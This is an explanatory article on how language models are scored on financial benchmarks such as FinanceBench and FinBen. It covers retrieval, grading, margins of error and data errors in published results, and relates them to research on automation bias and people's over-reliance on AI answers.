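# Financial benchmarks for language models and over-reliance on AI financial answers

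## What financial benchmarks and over-reliance are

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them financial questions, such as what a company earned last year, what a loan will cost or where to keep savings. Researchers compare models on these questions with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Investors use the same word for a market index against which they judge a fund. Developers and buyers often take a high benchmark score as a sign that a model is ready for use. But a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, and most benchmarks score answers that nobody acts on. Psychologists were studying how people act on wrong answers from machines well before ChatGPT, mostly in aviation and medicine.

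### One question and how researchers score it

*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) shows a table of Microsoft's revenue by product for the financial years that ended in June 2017, 2018 and 2019. One question about the table is "How much revenue came from Linkedin in 2018?" The relevant cell contains 5,259, and a line at the top of the table gives the unit as millions, so the answer key (the answers a benchmark treats as correct) lists 5,259 million. A model is wrong if it answers 6,754 million, which is the 2019 figure, or if it leaves out the unit and answers 5,259, which is too small by a factor of a million. A benchmark contains a few hundred or a few thousand such questions, and a model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the key.

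Figures like these come from filings, the reports that a listed company must submit to its regulator, such as the annual 10-K in the United States. A researcher can ask the LinkedIn question closed book, so that the model answers from memory alone, or open book, with documents supplied or searchable. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions about company filings, is intended as an open-book test because analysts work with documents in front of them.

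According to *AgenticRAG* (2026), the documents behind FinanceBench's 150 public questions average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Because filings are so long, software usually searches them first and passes only some passages to the model, a step called retrieval. *Bypassing Document Ingestion* (Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which the software cuts each document into chunks, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the chunks closest to the question. This process often damages tables. If a chunk contains the LinkedIn row but not the top of the table, the model gets the figure 5,259 without its unit. To find out how much of the problem comes from the search, researchers sometimes give the model the exact pages that contain the answer, which they call the oracle setting.

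An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools. For *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) built a harness, the software around an agent, with four tools: a web search, a search of the American regulator's filing database, a tool that saves web pages, and a tool that returns the saved text to the model. The model picks a tool, receives the result or an error message, and decides what to do next. The four models whose tool use the researchers analysed most closely averaged between 3.5 and 12.1 turns before answering.

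Grading gets harder as answers get longer. A program can easily check a number such as 5,259 against the correct answer, but it can't easily mark three paragraphs on why a company's margins fell. Researchers now often give that job to a second language model, called an LLM judge. Bigeard and colleagues split each expert answer into separate points to form a rubric, and the judge checks whether the model's answer contains each point. There is also a check for contradictions with the expert's answer. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses multiple-choice questions for its tests in corporate and personal finance, so that no judge is needed. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, since a person with a question about a pension doesn't supply a list of possible answers.

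### From sentiment labels to analysts' work

Early tests in this field were about tone. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013) collected about 5,000 sentences from financial news and press releases, which 16 annotators with a business education labelled positive, negative or neutral from an investor's point of view. "Profit was 10 million" is neutral, while a sentence in which profit rises sharply is positive. Tests of arithmetic followed in 2021 with TAT-QA and *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Eleven finance professionals wrote FinQA's 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large American companies, and set out each calculation as a short program of operations such as addition and division. The best system at the time got 65% right, compared with 91% for experts and 51% for members of the public recruited online. *ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues,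 2022) turned such questions into conversations. One example asks for the cost of a company's share-based pay in 2010, the related tax benefit, the sum of the two, the same sum for 2009, and the change between the years. The best system got 69% right and experts 89%. These systems are several generations old, so the gaps are weak evidence about current models.

FinQA questions come with fewer than 700 tokens of text and tables on average. FinanceBench's filings are roughly 170 times as long, and DocFinQA (2024) pairs the FinQA questions with the full reports, which are about 123,000 words each according to *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026). FinBen combines 42 datasets covering 24 kinds of language task. Later benchmarks tested agents. The best model scored 46.8% on the 537 questions of the Finance Agent Benchmark in 2025. By early 2026 the top score on a revised version was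 63.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but the two scores are only loosely comparable because the benchmark changed. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) still found few tests of a financial assistant's everyday duties, such as preparing documents from a client's records.

### Automation bias, trust and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition from Mosier and colleagues that describes automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking". The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a saver buys a fund because a chatbot understated the fee, although the fund's fact sheet is open in the next window.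 In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine missed it. For example, a borrower asks a chatbot to go through a loan contract, the chatbot doesn't mention the charge for early repayment, and the borrower signs without looking for one, as they otherwise would have.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured how often people missed events their automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students worked at a simulated flight display, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students with the aid missed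 an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found a similar split in medicine, where correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. So a tool can improve its users' average results while making them do much worse on the cases it gets wrong. It is unclear how far the sizes of these effects carry over to financial decisions, because Skitka's students were steering continuously and had seconds to react, while somebody choosing a mortgage can take a week.

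Skitka also asked the students how accurate they thought the aid's instructions were. They guessed 82% on average, while the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid but still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable. Trust, a belief or attitude that a survey can record, is therefore distinct from reliance, which is the behaviour of using the output in a decision. Someone may distrust chatbots in general and still copy a figure from one into a tax return because the deadline is close.

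Over-reliance means acting on AI output when it is wrong or unsuitable. The opposite failure, rejecting good advice, also costs money. Alberdi (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause, and therefore a remedy such as more training, when many different mechanisms can produce the same mistake. The objection is fair, and the definition used here does not imply blame. A person who follows an adviser that is right 95 times in 100 will act on some wrong answers, and may have had no easy way to spot them.

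### Expected loss per question

Three quantities decide how much damage wrong answers do:

**expected loss per question = chance the answer is wrong × chance the user acts on it when wrong × cost of the error**

Multiplying the first two gives the share of all questions on which a user acts on a wrong answer. The third is the average cost of those cases. Omissions also fit if an answer that leaves out something essential counts as wrong and doing nothing can count as acting on it.

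Suppose a bank replaces its chatbot with a more accurate one that also writes more convincingly. The numbers are invented.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions | 20% | 15% |
| Share of wrong answers that users accept | 60% | 85% |
| Harmful acceptances, as a share of questions | 12% | 12.75% |

The new chatbot makes a quarter fewer mistakes, but it harms slightly more of its customers. If each accepted error costs $200 on average, the expected loss per question rises from $24 to $25.50. The upgrade would have reduced the harm if users had accepted fewer than 80% of the new chatbot's wrong answers.

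This example understates the benefits of accuracy in two ways. Once a model is right more than 88% of the time, fewer than 12% of its answers are wrong, so harmful acceptances stay below 12% even if users accept every answer. The calculation also leaves out the gains from good advice. If customers accept right answers at the same rates as wrong ones, the share of questions on which they act on a correct answer rises from 48% to about 72%, and most customers are probably better off with the new chatbot. Even so, we can't conclude from a five-point rise in accuracy that harm has fallen without knowing how users behave.

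A benchmark score measures only the first factor. Stanford HAI notes that most widely used benchmarks test systems with no people involved, so they don't measure how often people accept wrong answers. They also don't measure what those errors cost. On the LinkedIn question, 6,754 million and 5,259 with no unit each count as one error, although a reader would probably dismiss revenue of $5,259 for a business unit and might well put the other figure in a spreadsheet. Skitka's experiment with students gives an example of the second factor, an acceptance rate of about 65% for wrong instructions.

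Even for the first factor, a score holds only for questions like those in the test. FinQA includes only pages with at most one table, and leaves out tables with more than 20 rows or a nested layout. Zhu and colleagues discarded about two thirds of their candidate tables. A score also depends on the mix of questions. Bigeard and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once as a plain percentage and once with each of their nine task categories counting equally. OpenAI's o3 model fell from 51.4% to 46.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode went from just ahead of o3 to just behind it. The margins of error are wide enough that the order may be chance, but the drop of five or six points comes purely from the weighting. A bank whose customers ask mostly about fees would need different weights.

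The framing of a question can matter more than its subject. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four leading models statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models avoided making a causal claim in 91.7% to 100% of trials when the prompt presented the material as an academic exercise, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice on the same statistics. A one-line request to reconsider cause and effect restored the caution in at least 71% of the cases where a model had dropped it, so the models could do the reasoning but mostly didn't when asked for advice. Okumura's scenarios were about companies adopting AI, so they don't show how large the drop would be for a question about savings or a loan.

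## FinanceBench: questions about company filings

Patronus AI, a company that used to offer a platform for testing language models, published FinanceBench in November 2023. Islam and colleagues wanted questions that analysts really ask and that have clear answers, so that the benchmark could serve as a "minimum performance standard". A system that fails on these questions is unfit for work with filings, but passing shows only that it meets the minimum.

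### Making the questions

The full set has 10,231 questions about 40 US-listed companies, 38 of them in the S&P 500. The answers come from 361 filings the companies released between 2015 and 2023. About three quarters of the filings are 10-Ks, and 93% of the questions come from them. Each question comes with an answer, the supporting passage and the passage's page number.

Twenty people with experience in finance joined the project. Five left because their work was poor, and the researchers discarded it. For the 925 "domain-relevant" questions, the team wrote 25 general questions, such as whether a company had paid a dividend in the past year, and annotators answered all 25 for each of 37 companies. Some questions don't fit every business. Gross margin means little for a financial services company, for example, so the annotator recorded that the question didn't apply and explained why. Annotators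 also wrote 1,323 "novel" questions, each about one company. They were instructed to ask realistic questions that take some reasoning.

A program generated the other 7,983 questions, 78% of the total. Two annotators copied standard figures, such as revenue and net income, from the main financial statements in the 10-Ks for 2015 to 2022. They looked for 18 figures in each filing and typically found about 14. The program combined some of the figures into ratios, such as net income as a share of revenue, and inserted figures and ratios into question templates with varied wording. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) reproduces one of these "metrics-generated" questions: "What is Amcor's year end FY2020 net AR (in USD millions)?" AR is accounts receivable, the money customers owe. The rest of the prompt is an instruction to answer as an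 analyst who can see only the balance sheet.

A senior analyst checked roughly 10% to 20% of each annotator's work every week, and at the end the team reviewed about a tenth of the domain-relevant and novel questions. A second person therefore probably never checked most of the answers. The templates add another risk, because one miscopied revenue figure would introduce an error into every ratio the program calculated from it.

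### A question about 3M

One of the public questions asks whether 3M was a capital-intensive business in 2022, meaning one that needs a lot of plant and equipment to produce its sales. The evidence includes the income statement on page 47 of 3M's 10-K for that year, which shows net sales of $34,229 million. The reference answer is no, based on three ratios: capital spending was 5.1% of revenue, fixed assets were 20% of total assets, and net income was 12.4% of total assets.

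To reach this answer, a system has to find the right year's filing among several from 3M. It then needs figures from three statements, including capital spending from the cash flow statement and assets from the balance sheet. It must read the 2022 column and calculate the ratios. Finally, it has to decide whether 5.1% is low, which arithmetic can't settle. Another analyst could choose other ratios or compare 3M with its competitors.

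A model can make a mistake in its calculation and still reach the right conclusion. If it divides by the 2021 sales, capital spending comes out at about 4.9% of revenue, and the answer is still no. Islam and colleagues marked an answer wrong if its calculation contradicted the evidence, even when the conclusion was right.

### The 2023 test

Islam and colleagues tested four models on 150 questions, 50 of each type. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic and Llama 2 from Meta. They ran these with different set-ups and prompt orders, for a total of 16 configurations and 2,400 answers. A member of the research team labelled each answer by hand as correct, wrong or a failure to answer, and the team discussed the difficult cases. They accepted small rounding differences and valid answers that differed from the key.

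The set-ups differed in how much of the search the researchers did for the model, from least in the closed-book test to most in the oracle setting. In the most realistic version, software searched one store of passages from all the filings. In an easier version, each filing had its own store, and the software only had to search the right one. In the long-context set-up, the researchers put the whole filing in the prompt, or roughly its first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens if it was too long. For metrics questions, the oracle setting supplied the relevant financial statements in full. The researchers published counts for eight configurations.

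| Set-up | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | GPT-4-Turbo | 14 | 5 | 131 | 9% |
| One store for all filings | Llama 2 | 29 | 104 | 17 | 19% |
| One store for all filings | GPT-4-Turbo | 29 | 20 | 101 | 19% |
| One store per filing | Llama 2 | 62 | 81 | 7 | 41% |
| One store per filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 75 | 17 | 58 | 50% |
| Filing in the prompt | Claude 2 | 114 | 32 | 4 | 76% |
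| Filing in the prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | 118 | 26 | 6 | 79% |
| Oracle | GPT-4-Turbo | 128 | 22 | 0 | 85% |

The published table lists 126 refusals in the closed-book row, but this report uses 131. With 126, the row adds up to only 145. The column total implies 131, and with that number everything adds up.

GPT-4-Turbo answered 29 questions correctly with the shared store, 75 when the software searched only the right filing, and 118 when the model could read the filing itself. It answered 128 (85%) correctly when given only the relevant pages, so most of the failures with the shared store came from the search.

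The long-context scores also depend on the order of the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo got 79% when the filing came first, but only 25% when the question did. Claude 2 fell from 76% to 37%. The order therefore affected the scores more than the choice between the two models. The researchers suspect that the models lost track of a question placed thousands of tokens before the end of the prompt. In the oracle setting, which used short extracts, putting the question first did slightly better, at 89% against 85%.

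### Refusals and wrong answers

The best-known result from the paper is that GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system failed on 81% of the questions. In that test, which used the shared store, the model refused to answer 68% of the questions and answered 13% incorrectly. Llama 2 with the same store had the same accuracy, 19%, but answered about 70% of the questions incorrectly.

Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning*, give an example of a refusal caused by failed retrieval. Asked for Verizon's quick ratio, which compares cash and customers' unpaid bills with the debts due within a year, a plain retrieval system replied that its passages didn't contain the necessary figures, and it didn't invent any. A system that could search repeatedly found $2,605 million in cash, $24,506 million in unpaid bills and $50,171 million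 in short-term liabilities, and calculated a ratio of 0.54.

This difference affects the expected loss per question more than the accuracy score does. If users accepted 60% of wrong answers from either model, they would act on a wrong answer for 8% of their questions with GPT-4-Turbo and the shared store, and for about 42% with Llama 2. A refusal also creates work, because somebody must then look up the figure, but that person knows it is missing.

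Better access to the documents did not reduce the number of wrong answers either. GPT-4-Turbo gave 20 wrong answers with the shared store, 26 with the whole filing in the prompt and 22 in the oracle setting. With better access, it almost stopped refusing and got most of the extra questions right. Between the shared store and the whole filing, accuracy rose from 19% to 79%, and errors fell from 41% to 18% of the questions it answered. Most users would prefer the long-context version, but the accuracy figures alone could make readers think errors had become rare, when their number had risen slightly.

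### What 150 questions can show

If we treat the 150 questions as a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for GPT-4-Turbo's long-context score is:

**1.96 × √(0.787 × 0.213 / 150) ≈ 0.065, or about 6.5 percentage points**

The score is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 72% to 85%, and Claude 2's 76% is well inside that range. Because both models answered the same questions, a sharper test is to count only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. GPT-4-Turbo got four more of these right than Claude 2 did. The evidence for ranking it first would be strongest if there were exactly four such questions and it got them all right. Two equally good models would produce a 4–0 result, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. Researchers usually want odds of one in twenty or less, so these data aren't enough to rank the two models, however the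 individual answers fell. With separate random samples, reducing the margin of error on the difference to three points would take about 1,500 questions per model.

The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 150 questions draw on 84 filings from 32 companies. Each of the 25 general questions also appears twice. A system that can't read one company's tables, or misunderstands one of the general questions, will tend to get several items wrong. This extra uncertainty is too small to explain the large differences in the 2023 results, such as 19% against 50%.

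The sample also has a different mix of questions from the full set. Metrics questions make up a third of the 150 but 78% of the 10,231, and 10-Ks supply about 75% of the sample's questions but 93% of the full set's. Most configurations did worst on the metrics questions, so they would probably score lower on the full set. For example, a system that gets 40% of the metrics questions and 60% of the others right scores 53% on the sample and would score about 44% on the full set. GPT-4-Turbo with the filing in its prompt did best on the metrics questions, so its score would probably rise. The full set isn't a better guide to what analysts ask, though. It contains so many metrics questions because they are easy to generate from a template.

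### Limits that the authors name

Islam and colleagues list several limits of the benchmark. Each question stands alone, while analysts often ask a series of questions and adjust each one based on the previous answer. No question compares two companies, partly because analysts said in interviews that they mostly ask about one at a time, and partly because two documents are much harder for a model to handle. Because the benchmark uses only public filings, it over-represents large companies with audited, well-written documents. Someone studying a private firm for a venture capital fund works with much messier material.

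Models can also answer some questions from general knowledge, such as what industry a company is in. The closed-book score of 9% suggests that there were few such questions in 2023, but GPT-4-Turbo refused so often that the score may understate how many it could have answered. The same test would be harder to interpret today, because newer models may have been trained on the public questions.

Finally, some answers in the key are contestable, as with 3M. FinanceBench accepted other valid answers, which a human grader can do more easily than a program. In *FinInteract* (2026), a test of deliberately ambiguous financial questions, GPT-4o matched the most obvious reading 37.0% of the time but the user's intended reading only 12.1% of the time, so its score depended heavily on which answer counted as correct. FinanceBench aimed for clear questions, so the effect there must be much smaller, but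 it could still change the grade on a handful of its 150 questions.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Islam and colleagues offer the 150 questions free for noncommercial use and license the full set. All the later scores below come from those 150 questions.

The highest score comes from a vendor, VectifyAI, whose *Mafin2.5-FinanceBench* (2025) reports 98.7% for the company's own system, or 148 of the 150 questions. *AgenticRAG*, by researchers at Microsoft, reports 92% with an agent and 94% in the oracle setting. *RIT-RAG*, by Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues (2026), reports up to 86.7%, and Zhu and colleagues report 73.2%.

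| Test | Model | Filings to search | Who graded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectifyAI | GPT-4o or DeepSeek v3 | All in one database | Program, with the company's annotators for disputed items | 98.7% |
| AgenticRAG, oracle | GPT-5-mini | None | LLM judge and manual review | 94% |
| AgenticRAG, agent | GPT-5-mini | 84 | LLM judge and manual review | 92% |
| Pulivarthi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 364 | LLM judge | 85.3% to 86.7% |
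| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 366 | LLM judge | 73.2% |

The progress since 2023 comes largely from better searching. Microsoft's agent first searches the whole collection and gets short extracts. It can then search for keywords within one filing, or open the filing at a chosen line and read up to 1,800 lines at a time. If the first attempt fails, it tries again, for up to 15 rounds. This takes about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. The agent scored within three questions of the oracle score, so it almost solved the search problem on this collection. But the collection held only the 84 filings that contain the answers. A real archive also has the same companies' filings for other years, with many nearly identical tables.

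Pulivarthi and colleagues at IBM tested that harder case with 364 filings. Their system searches for the 50 most promising sections, then shows the model where these sit in each filing's table of contents so that it can choose which ones to read. With Claude Haiku 4.5, plain retrieval found 35% of the known evidence and answered 41% of the questions correctly. An ordinary search agent found 71% of the evidence and answered 74% correctly. The table-of-contents system found only slightly more evidence, 73%, but answered 84% correctly. The likely reason is that 45% of what it read was evidence, compared with 12% for the ordinary agent. So irrelevant text can make a model miss the answer even when the right passage is in its prompt.

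VectifyAI's 98.7% is hard to compare with these results. It is higher than GPT-5-mini's score with the correct pages supplied, even though one of the two models behind it, GPT-4o, is older. The most likely explanation is a difference in grading. When VectifyAI considered a question ambiguous or invalid, or thought it had several valid answers, it left the decision to human annotators. That is reasonable for a question like the one about 3M, and VectifyAI also warns that the answer key may contain errors. But at this level a few generous decisions can change the score by several points, and the company was judging its own product. Zhu and colleagues used a stricter judge, which was given only the reference answer and the model's answer and rejected any answer with an essential part missing.

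VectifyAI built its system on PageIndex, its method for navigating a filing by its table of contents. When Pulivarthi and colleagues ran PageIndex on the 364 filings, it scored 66% to 77%, depending on the model and how they prepared the documents. Their version had to pick one filing at the start and could not switch if it was the wrong one. They adapted the method themselves as a comparison for their own system, so these scores aren't a fair estimate of the commercial product's performance. But the scores do suggest that the 98.7% depends on much more than the basic method.

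GPT-5-mini's results alone cover almost the whole range of scores. It got 49% with plain retrieval, 76% with IBM's ordinary search agent, 84% with the table-of-contents system, 92% with Microsoft's agent and 94% with the pages supplied. But scores often change little when researchers keep the set-up fixed and change the model. In the table-of-contents system, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini both got 84.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna got 85.3%, a difference of two questions. Microsoft's agent got 92.0% with GPT-5-mini and 91.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

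The public questions can therefore still expose a poor search system, but they no longer separate good models. At a score of 92%, the margin of error is a little over four percentage points. The oracle result leaves only nine questions for a better model to gain, and some of those may be disputes over the answer key. The ranking of methods can also change with the model. *SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies facts from a document into a database, removes contradictions and then answers from the database. According to Wizwand's *Long-document Question Answering on FinanceBench (FB)*, a compiled table of results, the system raised GPT-4.1's score from 82% to 89.3% but lowered Qwen3.5's from 84.7% to 82.1%.

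Developers also use the public questions to build their systems, which makes the scores less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on 100 examples from the public set, which leaves at most 50 for a clean test. Zhu and colleagues found that a system chosen by its score on a few questions can do worse than the original on others. One automatic method for improving an agent's harness tried nine versions on 30 of the questions and kept the best, which scored 84.4% on them, compared with 81.1% for the original. On 45 questions not used in the selection, the chosen version scored 67.1% and the original 76.9%.

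## FinBen: many financial language tasks in one suite

FinanceBench tests one skill, answering questions about filings. *FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) is meant to cover the rest of finance as well. The June 2024 version has 36 datasets covering 24 tasks in seven areas. The final version, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, adds six Spanish datasets and counts Spanish as an eighth area. It has 42 datasets but still 24 tasks, because the Spanish datasets repeat kinds of task that the suite already had in English.

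### What the suite contains

FinBen mostly reuses existing datasets, including FinQA, ConvFinQA, TAT-QA, the news sentences of Malo and colleagues, and German credit records from 1994. Other datasets came through *PIXIU* (2023), an earlier suite by some of the same researchers that already combined language tasks with stock prediction. Experts wrote prompts for the older datasets, which predate the testing of language models. The new material in the June version was 2,000 news summaries, 254 questions about European rules on derivatives, and a trading test on ten stocks.

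In both versions, Xie and colleagues report that 10.32% of the data is new. This is correct for the June version, where about 5,600 of 54,700 test cases are new. In the final version, they no longer count the news summaries as new and include about 14,400 Spanish cases, so the correct share is about 5%.

| Area | Datasets | Example | Nearest real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 7 | Find the people, organisations and places in a financial agreement | Filling a database from documents |
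| Textual analysis | 10 | Decide whether a central bank's sentence favours tighter or looser policy | Sorting news for an analyst |
| Question answering | 4 | Answer a question about European derivatives rules | A compliance officer's query |
| Text generation | 2 | Summarise a news article | A morning briefing |
| Risk management | 9 | Call a loan applicant "good" or "bad" from 20 attributes | A lending decision |
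| Forecasting | 3 | Say whether a share price will rise or fall, given past prices and tweets | A short-term trade |
| Decision-making | 1 | Buy, sell or hold a stock | A trade |

The tasks in the first four areas are steps in somebody's work rather than decisions. Labelling company names, for example, doesn't directly lead anyone to buy a share, but a wrong label may end up in a database that somebody later relies on.

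FinBen's risk management tasks look much closer to real decisions, since banks do have to approve loans and block payments, but they give the model far less information than a bank would have. In the Australian credit data, meaningless symbols replace the customers' details to protect their privacy. One of the card fraud datasets describes each payment by its amount and 28 numbers called V1 to V28, the output of a statistical transformation that hides what they originally measured. A bank would train a program on thousands of past payments to learn which values of V14, for example, tend to go with fraud. A language model that sees one payment and no labelled examples has almost no basis for judging whether it is fraudulent. A poor score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence about how the model would handle a payment described in words.

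### Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Fraud and bankruptcy are rare, which makes some common scores misleading. Suppose a model sorts payments into fraudulent and honest. Let TP be the number of frauds it flags, FN the frauds it misses, FP the honest payments it flags by mistake, and TN the honest payments it lets through. Then:

**accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)**

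**F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)**

**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))**

F1 combines the share of flagged payments that are frauds with the share of frauds that the model flags. Researchers can also calculate F1 for the honest payments by swapping the roles of the two classes. The weighted F1 is the average of the two values, weighted by the size of each class. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the model's labels and the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect model, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a model that is always wrong.

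Take 1,000 payments, 40 of them fraudulent. One model calls every payment honest. Another flags 90 payments and catches 30 of the 40 frauds.

| | Calls everything honest | Flags 90 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 | 30 |
| Honest payments flagged | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 93% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.47 |

For the first model, F1 is 0 on the frauds and 1,920/1,960, or 0.98, on the honest payments. The honest payments have 96% of the weight, so the average is 0.94. The MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, which is treated as 0 by convention. Accuracy ranks this useless model first, and weighted F1 is the same for both models. Only the MCC shows that one of them detects fraud. It doesn't show whether the second model is worth using, which depends on what a missed fraud costs compared with annoying 60 customers.

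The same pattern appears in FinBen's results. On bankruptcy data from Taiwan, Gemini, Mixtral and FinMA all have an F1 of 0.95 and an MCC of 0.00. On car insurance claims, Gemini, FinGPT, InternLM and Falcon have an F1 of 0.95 or 0.96 and an MCC of 0.00. Xie and colleagues explain that models which follow instructions poorly tend to put every case in one class. They don't state which kind of F1 they used, but the numbers fit a weighted average. If labeling every Taiwanese company as sound gives a weighted F1 of 0.95, about 97% of the companies in the data must be sound.

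On the card payments with the 28 anonymous numbers, FinGPT and InternLM reach an F1 of 1.00 but an MCC of 0.00. If they labeled every payment legitimate, at most about seven of the 2,278 payments can be fraudulent, since with more the F1 would round to less than 1.00. With so few frauds, even a good detector's score would depend heavily on luck.

### The results in 2024

The models in these tests are several generations old, so their scores don't show how current models perform. They were good at finding names and judging tone. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.77 at labelling people, places and organisations in news text, and 0.78 on Malo's sentiment sentences. FinMA, a small model that the PIXIU team had trained on financial tasks, did better on sentiment, with 0.88, and scored 0.97 against GPT-4's 0.86 on headlines about gold. But FinMA's training had included tasks of this kind, and it often failed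 on less familiar ones. It scored 0.08 at judging whether one social media post supports or attacks another, while GPT-4 scored 0.40.

Older models scored even higher on some of these tasks. FLANG-ELECTRA, a specialised model from 2022, labelled 92% of Malo's sentences correctly, compared with 76% for GPT-4. A firm that only wanted to sort news by tone therefore did not need a large general model in 2024.

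Scores fell to nearly zero on more complex extraction tasks. No model scored above 0.03 at marking which words in a passage describe a cause and which describe its effect, or at picking out the matching parts of a comparison. Every model scored 0.00 at labelling the numbers in financial documents.

The models predicted stock moves about as well as guessing. The best accuracy on any of the three datasets was 57%, and the highest MCC was 0.08. InternLM reached 57% on a dataset where its MCC was −0.03, so its answers had no useful relation to the price moves. More than half of the moves in that dataset probably went the same way, so a model could score 57% by mostly guessing that direction.

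Xie and colleagues conclude that language models lag behind traditional methods at forecasting. The best traditional method, SLOT, did outperform them, with 59% accuracy and an MCC of 0.21 on one dataset, but most of the others did no better than the language models. Logistic regression, for example, had an MCC between −0.04 and 0.04. The language models' poor results therefore seem to come largely from the difficulty of the task, because past prices and tweets contain little information about the next price movement.

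The gap between language models and traditional methods is clearer in risk management. On Polish bankruptcy data, a Bayesian method reached an MCC of 0.57, while the best language model, Gemini, got 0.14. On the card fraud data with readable descriptions, the best traditional method got 0.34 and the best language model got 0.16.

### Zeros and repeated numbers

Some results look more like faults in the test than failures of the models. In one summary task, all 22 models scored exactly 0.00 on two measures of how closely a summary matches the reference. One of these, BERTScore, compares meaning rather than exact words, and even weak answers usually score above zero on it. On the suite's other English summary task, the lowest BERTScore was 0.38.

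The likely cause of the zero scores is the prompt, which requires a list of ones and zeros marking whether each sentence of the transcript belongs in the summary. A model that writes a good summary in ordinary prose fails the task completely if the scoring software accepts only a list. The cause-and-effect task similarly requires a label such as "B-CAUSE" or "I-EFFECT" for each word, on a separate line. Following a format matters if another program has to read the output, but scores of zero don't show whether the models understood the text.

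FinQA has the same problem with numbers. GPT-4's 63% and ChatGPT's 58% come from an earlier paper. No model the FinBen team ran itself scored above 6%, and Gemini scored 0%. Yet Gemini scored 43% on ConvFinQA, which turns the same kind of question into a conversation and ought to be at least as hard. The FinQA prompt doesn't specify an answer format, and scoring requires an exact match, so "58.3%", "0.583" and a full sentence may all count as different answers. The team concluded that GPT-4 leads in question answering, but its lead on FinQA rests partly on comparing its score from the earlier paper with scores from the team's own runs.

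Three models each have the same pair of scores on eight of the nine risk datasets, including the German credit data, which is harder to excuse. GPT-4 has an F1 of 0.55 and an MCC of −0.02 on all eight, ChatGPT has 0.20 and −0.10, and the larger Llama 2 model has 0.17 and 0.00. The datasets cover loans, card fraud, bankruptcy and insurance claims, with very different shares of bad cases, so this much repetition can't plausibly be chance. Somebody probably copied one row into the others by mistake.

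The final published version still contains these numbers, so peer review did not catch them. This leaves at most two usable risk results for GPT-4, one of the eight repeated pairs and the result on the Australian credit data, where its MCC was a respectable 0.47. The Australian result is odd because the customers' details in that dataset are meaningless symbols. GPT-4 may have seen the data in training, since they have been public for many years. The near-chance results on stocks are more trustworthy because they vary from model to model and agree with most of the traditional methods.

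### MultiFinBen and the two FLAMEs

Later suites, from the FinBen team and others, try to fix FinBen's weaknesses. *MULTIFINBEN* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), written with several members of the FinBen team, argues that FinBen has too many easy tasks. It reports that models already score above 60% on seven of FinBen's eight text classification datasets without being shown any examples, which raises the overall score and hides the models' weaknesses.

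MultiFinBen has 36 datasets in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Greek. Language affects scores. When the models tested on FinBen sorted headlines by topic, GPT-4 got 65% in English and 60% in Spanish, but Gemini got 62% in English and only 23% in Spanish. Some MultiFinBen questions mix languages. Each comes with the main statements from an American company's filing and with news articles in all five languages. Three financial experts spent more than 130 hours preparing the questions. Other tasks use scanned documents, whose text a model has to extract, and recordings of companies' earnings calls.

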